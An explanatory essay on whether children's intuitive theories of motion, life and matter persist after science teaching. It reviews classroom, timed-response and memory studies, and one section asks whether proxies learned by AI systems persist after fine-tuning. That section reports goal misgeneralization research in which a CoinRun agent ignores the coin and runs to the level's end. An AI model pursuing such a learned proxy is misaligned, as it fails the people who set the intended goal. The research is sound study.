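# How early intuitive theories persist after later learning, and whether early proxies in AI systems do the same

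## What is an intuitive theory, and what would it mean for one to survive?

An intuitive theory is a set of linked everyday beliefs about some part of the world, such as motion or living things, that people form before any formal teaching and use to explain and predict events. Psychologists also call these folk theories or naive theories. According to Shtulman and Young, in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, children build them from innate concepts, their own observations and the beliefs of people around them. Most of these theories work well enough for everyday life. Many also contradict the science that children later study at school, and researchers disagree about what happens to the intuitive theory when a person learns the scientific one.

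Biologists, for example, tie life to metabolism, the use of energy to survive and reproduce. Young children know little about the organs that make metabolism possible, so they judge whether something is alive by whether it moves. Preschoolers say that the sun and the clouds are alive and that trees are not, as Young and Shtulman (2020) explain in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*. Both errors come from the idea that living things move by themselves. These mistakes typically last until about age ten.

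Children judge whether something is matter by whether they can see or feel it. Because they can't see or feel gases, they deny that air has weight or takes up space, but they count shadows, echoes and heat as matter. "How can it have weight—it just floats about," said one child about air, in an example from Rosalind Driver, a researcher in science education. Young children also understand weight differently. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On Differentiation*, found that younger children's idea of weight centred on how heavy a thing feels, and that children didn't distinguish weight from density until about eight or nine.

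The core of the intuitive theory of motion is a belief in impetus, which *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics* describes as a force inside a moving object that keeps it going. Someone who reasons this way about a ball thrown upwards will say that the hand put a force into the ball, that this force wears off on the way up, and that gravity then takes over. In Newton's mechanics, if we ignore the air, the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand is gravity, which slows the ball, stops it and brings it down. The intuitive theory assumes that an object needs a force to keep moving, whereas in Newton's mechanics it needs one only to accelerate.

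Researchers disagree about whether such beliefs should be called theories. In *Bundles of Contradiction*, Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) use the word for a network of causal and explanatory beliefs that has the structure and function of a scientific theory, whether or not the person who holds it can put it into words or would endorse it. Because the definition doesn't require endorsement, a physicist can have a theory of motion that they would reject if asked.

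### From replacement to coexistence

Some learning only adds or corrects facts. A child who learns that a particular mushroom is poisonous revises a belief but can keep the same concepts of mushroom and poison. Conceptual change is learning that alters the concepts themselves. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey illustrates the difference in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000) with preschoolers who insist that cars are alive. In her account, these children have a different concept of life from adults, and what they say is true given what they mean by "alive".

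Concepts can change by splitting, as when Galileo separated average from instantaneous velocity, or when a child's single notion of "not alive" divides into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. They can also merge. Aristotle had treated natural motion (a stone falling, a plant growing) and violent motion (something an agent causes) as different in kind, and Galileo combined them. Children do something similar when they group animals and plants together as living things. Carey also describes a classroom puzzle that shows how much the old and new concepts can differ. A teacher asks pupils to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, then of half a grain, then half of that. Most agree that at some point the rice weighs 0 grams. The puzzle is how a pile that weighs 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. For a child whose "weight" means felt weight, zero is a reasonable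 answer, and the child sees a problem with it only after beginning to think of weight as something every bit of matter has.

For a long time researchers assumed that such a change overwrites or restructures the old theory, which then no longer exists. This is the replacement view. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) presented an influential model of learning, drawn largely from the philosophy of science of its day. In this model, students sometimes fit a new phenomenon into the concepts they have (assimilation). When they cannot, they must "replace or reorganize" their central concepts (accommodation). Accommodation is likely when the student is dissatisfied with the existing concept and finds the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful. The paper does say that many concepts stay in place even in a major reorganisation, and that some of them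 guide it. But it focuses on when one central concept comes to replace another, and does not separately address what happens to the old one. Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, likewise took the aim of science teaching to be replacing students' old mental frameworks with new ones. Young and Shtulman compare the replacement view to remodelling a house, which erases the original floor plan.

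The coexistence view holds that the earlier theory stays in the mind beside the later one and can still affect judgement. Shtulman and Lombrozo argue that the dominant models of conceptual change all assumed replacement, even those that described it as slow and full of intermediate steps, and that concepts "do not always change; they sometimes proliferate". Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which educated adults answer questions quickly. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who wrote about children's learning, had already observed in *Microworlds*, a chapter of *Mindstorms* (1980), that when new knowledge contradicts old, a learner may reconcile the two, abandon one, or keep both in separate mental compartments. Shtulman and Lombrozo go further than Papert because they think this separation is incomplete, so the two theories can compete to answer the same question.

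Shtulman and Lombrozo favour the explanation that people keep a theory they know to be wrong because it is still useful. To explain a giraffe's neck with the intuitive theory of evolution, a person only has to ask how a long neck helps the giraffe. To explain it with the scientific theory, they need to know the traits of ancestral giraffes, the selection pressures on them and the costs of a long neck, and most people don't know these things about most animals. This is a plausible reason why old theories might last, but it isn't evidence that they do.

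Andrea diSessa rejects the assumption, shared by the replacement and coexistence views, that people have an intuitive theory of physics to replace or keep. In his view, called knowledge in pieces, everyday physical knowledge is a loose collection of small, context-dependent ideas. *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"* (2018) calls one important class of these ideas p-prims. Examples are that more effort produces more result, and that the greater of two competing influences prevails. Such ideas work in some situations and fail in others, so diSessa thinks it a mistake to class them as true or false, or to say that a person believes them. A student also cannot simply consider a p-prim and reject it, because people have no common words for p-prims and may not know that they use them. Learning physics then consists largely of using old ideas in new roles. Researchers disagree about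 whether theories or fragments better explain the experimental data.

Two of diSessa's interview subjects show how hard it can be to tell whether an idea has persisted. When asked what happens when you toss a ball, J immediately gave the physicist's answer, that gravity is the only force acting on it. But when the interviewer asked what happens at the peak, she began to revise her account. She tried air resistance as a second force, then settled on an upward force from the hand that balances gravity at the peak and then gives way to it. After several sessions of criticism and a computer-based lesson, she gave a faultless one-force explanation, but she went back to two forces when the interviewer asked her to leave out an incidental remark about energy. She felt that the two accounts were the same. K started with two forces, changed her mind under similar questioning, explained why, and never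 used the second force again in the interviews. Scoring only their first answers would have been misleading, because J's was correct and K's was not.

### What "persists" can mean

Saying that an intuitive theory persists can mean that it is still stored, that it still affects processing, or that the person still believes it. The first claim is the weakest, because a theory must be stored in some form for a person to believe it or be slowed down by it. But a stored theory may have no effect, and a theory may slow down a person who completely rejects it.

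The best evidence that an old idea stays stored would be its return, without reteaching, after damage to the newer knowledge. Something like this happens in Alzheimer's disease. Shtulman and Young describe a study by Zaitchik and Solomon in which patients, asked to name living things, often named animals and rarely plants. With no time limit, they mostly judged fire and wind to be alive, and when they defined life they mentioned movement more often than breathing or growing. Elderly people without the disease did not answer like this. The obvious explanation is that the disease removed the later theory and exposed one that had been there since childhood, but patients who had lost the biology could also have arrived at the childhood idea afresh, because they can still see that fire and wind move. A cleaner test would use a belief that people held as children and could not easily work out again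 from present experience.

An effect on processing should show up even in people who answer correctly. If adults take longer to confirm that dust has weight than that bricks have weight, and the two statements are otherwise well matched, then something about dust is slowing them down. Young and Shtulman report that short tutorials on life and matter helped adults close the gap in accuracy between counterintuitive and intuitive statements, but the gap in response time remained. An intact childhood theory could cause such a delay, but perhaps so could a few loose associations, such as between dust and lightness.

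To tell whether a person still believes the old idea, we can look at whether they assert it when they understand the question and have time to think, preferably in more than one setting and with some consequence attached. Even then, what people say may not match what they do. In an experiment by Subbotsky that Shtulman and Lombrozo recount, adults saw a box that appeared to damage a stamp inside it after a "magic spell". All of them said it was a trick, but a third refused to put their driving licence in the box, and two-thirds refused to put in their passport. Their refusal could reflect a lingering belief in magic or ordinary caution with important documents.

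J kept offering the two-force account in unhurried conversation, so she was still using the old idea and not just storing it, though diSessa would not want to call it a belief. Judging by what she said, K had stopped believing it. Nobody timed her answers, so we don't know whether she still had the idea stored or would have been slower on questions about tossed balls.

All of this assumes that the person has learned the science, which is often in doubt. Carey cites a study of fifth-graders, most of whom would be ten or eleven, who had just finished a two-week unit on the brain that covered the autonomic nervous system. They were as likely as children who had not taken the unit to think that the brain has nothing to do with breathing or sneezing. They kept the old idea because they had not learned the new one, so the result does not require that they held two theories at once. Carey interpreted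 similar errors among physics students the same way, as evidence that the course had not taught what its teachers had hoped.

Partial learning is harder to rule out. Shtulman and Lombrozo consider whether what looks like coexistence is a replacement that stopped midway. Their main reply is that signs of conflict also appear in experts, who can hardly have stopped midway. For any one person, the minimum check is whether, given enough time, they give the scientific answer to the same question and can explain or apply it. A wrong answer from someone who has never passed such a check is weak evidence that an intuitive theory has survived later learning.

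### The question about AI systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step changes the weights *w* to *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error, ∇*L* its slope with respect to each weight, and *η* a small step size. When a network learns by acting, as in a game, a similar procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on new data or a new objective, starting from the weights the earlier training left.

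A proxy is something other than the intended goal that a trained system responds to or pursues because the two went together in training. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2018), in which a character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

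Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, saw their version of the agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Varied training levels largely prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. When Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, their agent could find coins anywhere. But the varied coins were part of the agents' original training, so these experiments don't show what happens when an agent settles on the proxy first and learns better later, as a child does who first judges what is alive by whether it moves and hears about metabolism years later.

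Suppose engineers take the agent that runs right and fine-tune it on levels with scattered coins until it collects them every time. "Run right" might be gone from the weights. It might also remain but have no effect, slightly bias the agent's choices in levels where the coin lies to the left, or control its behavior again in some situation the fine-tuning did not cover. The question is which of these happens in trained networks, and whether the human evidence helps predict it.

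## Do physics students keep their naive beliefs after instruction?

Much of the early human evidence comes from physics courses. Researchers asked students who had already studied mechanics simple questions about moving objects, and many answered in terms of impetus.

Suppose you toss a coin straight up at 5 metres per second, with no air resistance. Once it leaves your hand, the only force on it is gravity, which pulls it down with a constant force *mg* (its mass times the strength of gravity). This force reduces the upward speed by about 10 metres per second every second, so after a quarter of a second the coin is rising at 2.5 metres per second, and after half a second it stops for an instant and begins to fall. The force points down even while the coin is rising, and it is still *mg* at the top, where the coin's speed is zero.

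Students who think in terms of impetus add an upward force from the hand that fades after the throw. According to *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016), they commonly say that this force is greater than gravity while the coin rises, equal to it at the top and smaller on the way down. This is wrong in Newton's mechanics, because a coin with a net upward force on it would speed up as it rose. But it nearly fits the coin's velocity, which points up, shrinks to zero and then points down. The students may be using "force" to mean something closer to what physicists call velocity or momentum.

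In 1982 the education researcher John Clement reported that many university students in introductory mechanics drew an upward force on a tossed coin halfway through its rise. A correct drawing has only a downward arrow. In interviews, some students called the upward arrow "the force of the throw". Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, report that 75% of the drawings in Clement's study had this error and note that the students made them after instruction.

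In the other classic problem, someone shoots a ball through a curved tube lying flat, and the student draws the ball's path after it comes out. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube, so it goes straight. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, gave university students several problems of this sort. Over half made striking errors, and many drew the ball still curving. Of the 47 students, 32 had taken physics at school or college. Robertson and colleagues put the share of impetus-like drawings in this study at 33%, much lower than Clement's figure for the coin.

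*The possibility of an impetus heuristic* (Hubbard, 2022) reports that participants who had taken college physics made the fewest errors on these problems, and those without even a high-school course made the most. The courses may have helped, or people with a better feel for motion may be more likely to choose physics. To separate these explanations, researchers need to test the same students before and after a course.

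### What a mechanics course changes

The usual test for naive beliefs in physics is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and two colleagues published in 1992. It has 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each, and many of the wrong answers come from interviews in which students explained their own ideas. Guessing gives a score of about 20%. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, points out that someone who reads the questions carefully but doesn't understand Newtonian mechanics may do even worse, because the wrong answers are so attractive.

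One question concerns a lift that a cable pulls upwards at a constant speed, so the upward pull of the cable equals the downward pull of gravity. In *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013), 92% of introductory students got this question wrong before instruction and 76% got it wrong afterwards. The share who chose an answer based on the idea that a constant net force produces a constant velocity fell only from 82% to 72%. Nearly all the students who were still wrong after instruction therefore chose an answer based on this intuitive idea, which is hard to explain as guessing.

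To compare whole courses, Hake used the normalised gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that a class actually makes:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the average percentage scores before and after the course. A class that goes from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, so *g* = 15/60 = 0.25. Raw gain is a poor way to compare classes because a class that starts high has less room to improve. In Hake's data, classes with higher starting scores tended to have smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49), but normalised gains were almost unrelated to starting scores (+0.02).

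Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. Fourteen were traditional courses, in which students mostly listened to lectures, followed set laboratory recipes and took exams on standard problems. Their average gain was 0.23. The other 48 made substantial use of what Hake calls interactive engagement, meaning activities in which students think through the concepts and get immediate feedback from other students or an instructor. Their average gain was 0.48, and none of the 62 courses reached 0.7. For a class that starts at 40%, a gain of 0.23 means a final score of about 54%, and 0.48 means about 69%.

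Hake asked for data in talks and on mailing lists, which favours instructors with good results to report. He thought that many poor results from traditional courses also went unreported because they were embarrassing. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) gathered a much larger set of published results on this test and a similar one, from about 45,000 students in about 600 university and college classes in the United States and Canada. Interactive classes again gained more than traditional ones. Class size, type of institution and the average entrance-test scores of its students made no detectable difference to the gains. Selective publication could still have inflated the averages, as Von Korff and colleagues acknowledge, although at least one instructor published a negative gain.

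If changing the teaching method can double the gain, then the low gains in traditional courses came at least partly from the teaching, and we can't infer from them that impetus beliefs are especially resistant to change. *Repeat a physics course more than once* (2021) reports that impetus errors were the most prominent wrong answers among engineering students, some of whom were taking a course for the third time. This result calls for the same caution, because those students were presumably repeating the course because they had not learned enough physics.

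High scores are also hard to interpret. Hake mentions a dispute about whether a student who does well on the inventory has acquired a unified concept of force, though most physicists would agree that a student who does badly lacks one. We also can't tell from a correct answer at the end of a course whether the student has lost the old idea or merely stopped choosing it.

Impetus answers may also have become less common. Robertson and colleagues gave versions of the old problems to students at six American universities after they had studied forces. The coin problem was answered by 644 students, the curved-tube problem by 214 and a pendulum problem by 429. Robertson's team counted a drawing as impetus-like if either of two coders did, but such drawings were still less common than in the original studies on all three problems. On the pendulum problem, the original researchers found that 63%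 of drawings wrongly included a horizontal force that keeps the ball swinging. In the new samples, even counting every horizontal arrow as this error, the figure was 14.5% overall, ranging from 4.5% at one university to 36.8% in a course at another.

The original pendulum study used high-school students, so that comparison is loose. The new university samples also probably included too many wealthy students to represent the country. Robertson and colleagues consider several explanations for the drop: fewer students may now arrive with the idea, the older papers may have overgeneralised, or teaching may have improved, since all the courses in the new study drew on physics education research. Hake's results make better teaching a plausible part of the explanation. The variation between samples is still hard to reconcile with the claim that most students everywhere keep an impetus belief through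 instruction.

Students from different countries also respond differently to particular questions. Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, compared 4,750 students in the United States, tested before their courses, with 1,016 students at the University of Johannesburg. They used a statistical model to estimate whether each student had mastered three skills (using vectors, relating concepts to one another and reading graphs), then checked whether students with the same estimated skills did equally well on each question. They found large differences between the countries on 14 of the 30 questions, mostly those about force and about objects in contact. Naylor and colleagues think that students in the two places reason differently. Language or wording might also explain some of the gap, because matching students on three broad skills leaves many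 other differences uncontrolled.

### Correct answers and impetus together

Some students give the right answer and still find it counterintuitive. Redish and Smith (2008), in *Looking Beyond Content*, describe a lesson by Andrew Elby on Newton's third law, which states that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard. Elby first asks about a truck that rams a parked car. Most students' common-sense answer is that the truck exerts the larger force. He then gives the truck a mass of 2,000 kg and the car 1,000 kg, says that the truck slows by 5 metres per second, and asks how much speed the car gains. Students tend to feel that the car should react twice as much because it has half the mass, so it gains 10 metres per second.

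That second intuition is correct. The truck loses 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 units of momentum, and the car gains the same amount (1,000 × 10). The collision lasts equally long for both, so the forces on them are equal. The students were right that the car reacts more, but they mistook its larger change in speed for a larger force.

In classes with a standard discussion session, about 45% of students answered the inventory's third-law questions correctly, but only about 25% answered correctly and also said that the answer was intuitive. When Elby's one-hour lesson replaced the discussion session, the figures were about 85% and 75%. So in the standard classes, roughly half of the correct answers did not seem intuitive to the students who gave them. Redish and Smith argue that when teachers try to replace a misconception, students build a second set of associations for physics class and keep the intuitive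 set for everywhere else. The numbers fit this explanation, but students might instead have memorised a rule without understanding it and called the answer unintuitive for that reason alone.

Experiments on memory avoid this problem because nobody has to report what seems intuitive. If you watch an object move across a screen and vanish, you will probably remember it vanishing slightly further along its path than it did. Psychologists call this shift representational momentum. They can use it to study what people expect a moving object to do, without mentioning force or physics.

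Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001), in *Impetus beliefs as default heuristics*, used the forward shift in people's memory of a moving target's position to compare their expectations with their explicit knowledge. Without air, a marble and a cannonball launched upward at the same speed rise together, because gravity slows them equally regardless of mass. People who think in terms of impetus expect the lighter object to rise faster. Consistent with that expectation, small rising targets shifted further forward in memory than large ones. If the shift had followed physical momentum, which grows with mass, the large targets would have shifted further. Hubbard reports that participants' responses fitted impetus even when they knew the relevant Newtonian principles.

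These memory errors differ from wrong answers on a test. A student who draws an upward arrow on the coin has had time to think and has given the wrong explanation. The physics experts in Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's study could give the right explanation, so we can't blame their errors on a course that failed to teach them. Their errors are better evidence than any inventory score that a person can learn physics and still keep older expectations about how things move.

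It is less clear that the older expectation is a theory, or that it dates from childhood. If you throw a pebble and a brick with the same effort, the pebble leaves your hand faster and goes higher. After years of throwing things, anyone could learn to expect small objects to rise fast without having any belief about an internal force.

Other memory experiments fit the impetus explanation more closely, though not all of them compared people's memory with their knowledge of physics. Hubbard describes one by Freyd and Jones in which the forward shift was larger for a ball that kept curving after it left a spiral tube than for one that went straight. In Hubbard's own experiments, when one object struck another and set it moving, the struck object shifted less in memory than an object that moved by itself, as though people expected it to use up its impetus and stop. Choi and Scholl objected that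 the smaller shift might simply result from the presence of two objects and one continuous motion. Hubbard then tested a case that also had these features, but in which the first object kept pushing the second. The pushed object shifted more than the struck one, as the impetus explanation predicts, since constant pushing would keep renewing its impetus.

### Evidence against a general impetus theory

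People don't apply the idea of impetus to every object that leaves a curved path, as they should if they held it as a general theory. Hubbard reports that fewer people predict a curved path for water leaving a curved hose than for a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people correct and incorrect paths for the ball, either in motion or as still pictures, and adults were better at choosing the correct path when they saw the motion. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people also did better when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube.

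Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and the school-aged children did worse. If the belief in curved motion were among a child's first ideas, the youngest children should have made the most errors. The belief seems to appear, or at least to start affecting drawings, only around the time children start school.

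Hubbard explains many of these inconsistencies by proposing that impetus is a heuristic that people use when they have little information, and that it gives roughly correct predictions with little effort. The predictions are roughly correct because friction and air resistance stop most moving objects in everyday life. People should rely on the heuristic more when they see a still picture, which gives less information than a moving one. This explanation is reasonable, but if every exception counts as a limit on when the heuristic applies, it is hard to say what result would refute it.

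Other psychologists doubt that people need an impetus rule. In "noisy Newton" models, people predict events by mentally simulating approximately correct mechanics with uncertain inputs, such as the speeds and masses of the objects. Suppose you watch two balls collide and have to say which is heavier. If you knew their exact speeds, you could work out the answer from the conservation of momentum. But you see the speeds only roughly, so you will sometimes be wrong, especially when the masses are close. A researcher might mistake these errors for evidence that you hold a false theory. These models fit many of people's judgements about physical events.

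Simulation models explain judgements about force less well. Hubbard reports that when one object strikes another and sets it moving, people say the first exerts more force on the second than the second exerts on the first. A Newtonian simulation would make the two forces equal. However, the raters may have been using "force" in its everyday sense, in which the object that starts the action has more force. The tossed coin suggests that the simulation and impetus accounts could both be partly right. Most people can catch a coin, so they must predict its path fairly well, yet many of them would draw an upward force on it. Simulation could explain how they catch it, and an impetus idea could explain what they draw. The curved-tube drawings are harder to explain with simulation models, because people get the path itself wrong.

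### Incomplete learning or two ideas at once?

Most of the classroom evidence shows incomplete learning. The students who drew an upward force on Clement's coin, or said that the cable pulled harder than gravity, had time to think and still gave the intuitive answer. Some may have held both ideas, like diSessa's interview subject J, who began with the physicist's answer and then convinced herself there was a second force. We can't identify those students from a single drawing.

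Other students seem to have changed the old idea into a better one. Robertson and colleagues, in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, quote a student who thought that a "force of movement" kept the pendulum swinging. Others wrote that a force had started the ball moving but no longer acted on it, or that the ball kept going because of its momentum. These last two answers keep the idea that something must account for the motion but drop the claim that a force has to sustain it. A student who moves from the first answer to either of the others has revised the original idea, rather than discarding it or keeping it intact beside a new one.

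Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's participants provide the best evidence here that an old idea can persist beside a learned one, and the students who found their own correct answers counterintuitive provide weaker evidence. Neither result shows that the older idea is a theory that survives from childhood. To show that, researchers need to start from beliefs documented in young children and then look for signs of conflict in adults who reject them, for example by timing their judgements of true and false statements.

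## What happens when educated adults must answer quickly?

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel, his student at Occidental College, looked for conflict between childhood theories and later science by timing undergraduates as they judged short statements about the natural world. If learning science leaves a childhood theory in place rather than erasing it, students should take longer and make more mistakes on statements that contradict the theory than on statements that agree with it.

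### How the task works

The researchers wrote their statements in sets of four. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, give this set about matter:

| | True in the intuitive theory | False in the intuitive theory |
|---|---|---|
| True in science | A log can be cut in half | A grain of sand can be cut in half |
| False in science | A shadow can be cut in half | An idea can be cut in half |

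Someone who thinks of matter as whatever people can see or feel will accept the statement about the shadow. They will doubt the one about the grain of sand, much as Carey's pupils thought that rice weighs nothing once the pieces are small enough. These two statements are incongruent, which means that the intuitive and scientific answers differ, while the statements about the log and the idea are congruent. The response lag is the extra time that people take to judge incongruent statements correctly.

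It may not be obvious why the researchers needed all four. Suppose they had compared only the log with the shadow. People might take longer over the shadow because it conflicts with intuition, or because the correct answer is "false" and people are slower to answer "false" than "true". With four statements, this second effect cancels out. Say that the log takes *t* milliseconds, that answering "false" adds *b*, and that conflict with intuition adds *c*. Then the idea takes *t* + *b*, the sand *t* + *c*, and the shadow *t* + *b* + *c*. The lag is the average for the incongruent pair minus the average for the congruent pair:

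[(*t* + *c*) + (*t* + *b* + *c*)]/2 − [*t* + (*t* + *b*)]/2 = *c*

This assumes that answering "false" adds the same amount of time in both pairs. The design also prevents a bias toward answering "true" from creating a difference in accuracy between congruent and incongruent statements, because a student who answered "true" every time would get half of each right.

All four statements contain the words "can be cut in half", so any difficulty with that phrase affects both pairs equally. The statements still differ in length ("a grain of sand" is longer than "a log"), so Shtulman and Valcarcel kept the average number of words about the same for each type of statement across the whole test.

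Even with balanced statements, it is odd to ask whether someone can cut a shadow. Some of the scoring is also debatable. The researchers counted "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists largely of hot gas and soot, so students who knew this had good reason to answer "true". They also counted "sound travels through foam" as false, although foam only weakens sound. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one statement.

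### Two hundred statements in ten subjects

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, had 65 students judge 200 of these statements by pressing one key for "true" and another for "false". The statements covered five concepts in each of ten subjects. The instructions asked the students to answer as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, but there was no time limit for each answer. Each answer took just under four seconds on average.

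| Subject | Congruent, % correct | Incongruent, % correct | Extra time for incongruent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90 | 74 | 0.60 |
| Germs | 90 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | 78 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Matter | 90 | 61 | 0.40 |
| Physiology | 94 | 71 | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 83 | 66 | 0.24 |
| Evolution | 72 | 47 | 0.17 |
| Mechanics | 78 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Thermodynamics | 85 | 61 | 0.56 |
| Waves | 81 | 59 | 0.37 |

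The students were less accurate on incongruent statements in every subject. The times in the table include wrong answers, but when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the lag was still statistically significant in every subject except inheritance.

In evolution and mechanics, students got only about half of the incongruent statements right, no better than guessing. Many of their correct answers may have been guesses, so a lag in those subjects is poor evidence that a learned theory is competing with an older one. Fractions and physiology provide better evidence because most students know that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 and that coral is alive, yet they still took at least half a second longer, on average, over the incongruent statements in these subjects.

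The larger study, Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), used the same method with 150 students. The students had taken an average of about three college courses in science and mathematics, and their overall accuracy ranged from 59% to 89%. They took almost half a second longer to respond to incongruent statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Shtulman and Harrington report that the conflict appeared for 43 of the 50 concepts (86%) and in virtually all of the students. It appeared for true statements that intuition rejects, such as "air is composed of matter", and for false ones that intuition accepts, such as "humans are descended from chimpanzees".

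The lag turned up for 43 concepts, so strange or badly worded statements are much less likely to explain it than if it had turned up for only three or four.

It is hard to tell from the 2011 paper whether theories that people outgrow sooner cause less trouble, as we might expect, because the results for response time are inconsistent. Shtulman and Valcarcel report a lag of 375 milliseconds in the subjects where children usually change their concepts before about age ten (the first five in the table) and 507 milliseconds in the others. But the paper's figures for the separate subjects average about 376 and 300 milliseconds, which is the opposite pattern. The accuracy gap was a little larger in the later subjects (23 points against 19).

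A more serious problem is that students may learn counterintuitive ideas less well. Someone who is unsure whether pressure produces heat will hesitate, whether or not they still hold a childhood theory of heat. Scientific American replies that people who know a subject better should answer faster, yet the students with the highest overall accuracy were especially slow on incongruent statements. But students who take more time over hard statements will probably get more of them right, so their slowness may have caused their high scores. Stronger evidence would come from people who clearly know the right answer and are still slow.

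### Biologists and the word "alive"

In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked educated adults to decide quickly whether various things were alive. They focused on the childhood idea that living things are the ones that move by themselves. The living things included plants, such as orchids and elms, and animals, such as pigs and sharks. The nonliving things included comets and rivers, which move and occur in nature, and brooms and towels, which do neither.

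Undergraduates were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. They also had more trouble with nonliving things that move or occur in nature than with still or manufactured ones. The same categories confuse young children.

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill then repeated the experiment with university biology professors and found the same effects. The professors had less trouble with plants than the undergraduates did, but were still slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. With nonliving things such as clouds and rivers, they were not much better than the undergraduates, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. This makes some sense, because biologists get a lot of practice thinking of plants as living things and very little thinking of clouds as nonliving.

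Poor learning can't explain these results, since every biology professor knows that an elm is alive. Either the childhood theory or a looser association must make the elm harder to classify as alive than the pig.

### Purposes in nature

Asked why rocks are pointy, children often prefer an answer like "so that animals won't sit on them and smash them". This explanation is teleological, meaning that it appeals to a purpose. Teleological explanations are fine for pencils, which people make for writing, and most adults accept them for body parts such as ears. Children also accept them for rain, rocks and whole animals, but become more selective by early adolescence.

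The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has argued that children's preference for purpose explanations never goes away and that adults only suppress it. Kelemen and Rosset tested this in *The Human Function Compunction* (2009) by showing undergraduates explanations of natural events and asking whether each was correct. Some students saw each statement for 3.2 seconds, some for 5 seconds, and others for as long as they liked. The hurried students accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". But they made no more errors than the unhurried students on control statements, which included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes".

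The deadline in this experiment was not strictly enforced. The researchers projected the statements onto a screen and the students ticked boxes on paper, so a student could still answer after a statement had disappeared. Later experimenters used computers that stopped accepting answers when the time ran out.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested 80 physical scientists, including physicists, chemists and geographers. Half had 3.2 seconds to judge each statement, and half had no time limit. Jarrett (2012), in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, reports that the hurried scientists accepted 29% of the unwarranted purpose statements, compared with 15% for the unhurried ones. On control statements, the two groups differed by only 3 percentage points.

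College students and members of the public accepted about 50% of the purpose statements, compared with 22% for the scientists as a whole. Even with 3.2 seconds to answer, the scientists usually gave the scientific answer. In a follow-up study, humanities academics also accepted more purpose statements when hurried, but they accepted fewer than college students did and no more than the physical scientists. If scientific training in particular were suppressing the old idea, the scientists should have done better than the humanities academics. Long education in general, or whatever leads people to pursue it, seems to matter more.

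Some of the scientists may never have rejected purposes in nature, so their hurried answers may have been close to what they believed as adults. Jarrett notes that those who held religious beliefs, or who thought of nature as one big organism, were more likely than their colleagues to accept purpose explanations under time pressure.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

These experiments compared different things, though people often describe them all as showing that educated adults go back to childhood ideas under time pressure. Shtulman and Harrington, for example, write that the adult pattern for living things "gives way to the child-like pattern" when adults must answer quickly.

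| Study | Time allowed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shtulman and Valcarcel | Participants asked to be quick, with no deadline | Congruent and incongruent statements | Slower correct answers and more errors on incongruent statements |
| Goldberg and Thompson-Schill | Participants asked to be quick | Plants and animals; different sorts of nonliving things | Slower and less accurate answers for plants and for moving or natural nonliving things |
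| Kelemen and Rosset | 3.2 seconds, 5 seconds or no limit | Hurried and unhurried students | Hurried students accepted more purpose explanations |
| Kelemen and colleagues | 3.2 seconds or no limit | Hurried and unhurried scientists | Hurried scientists accepted more purpose explanations |

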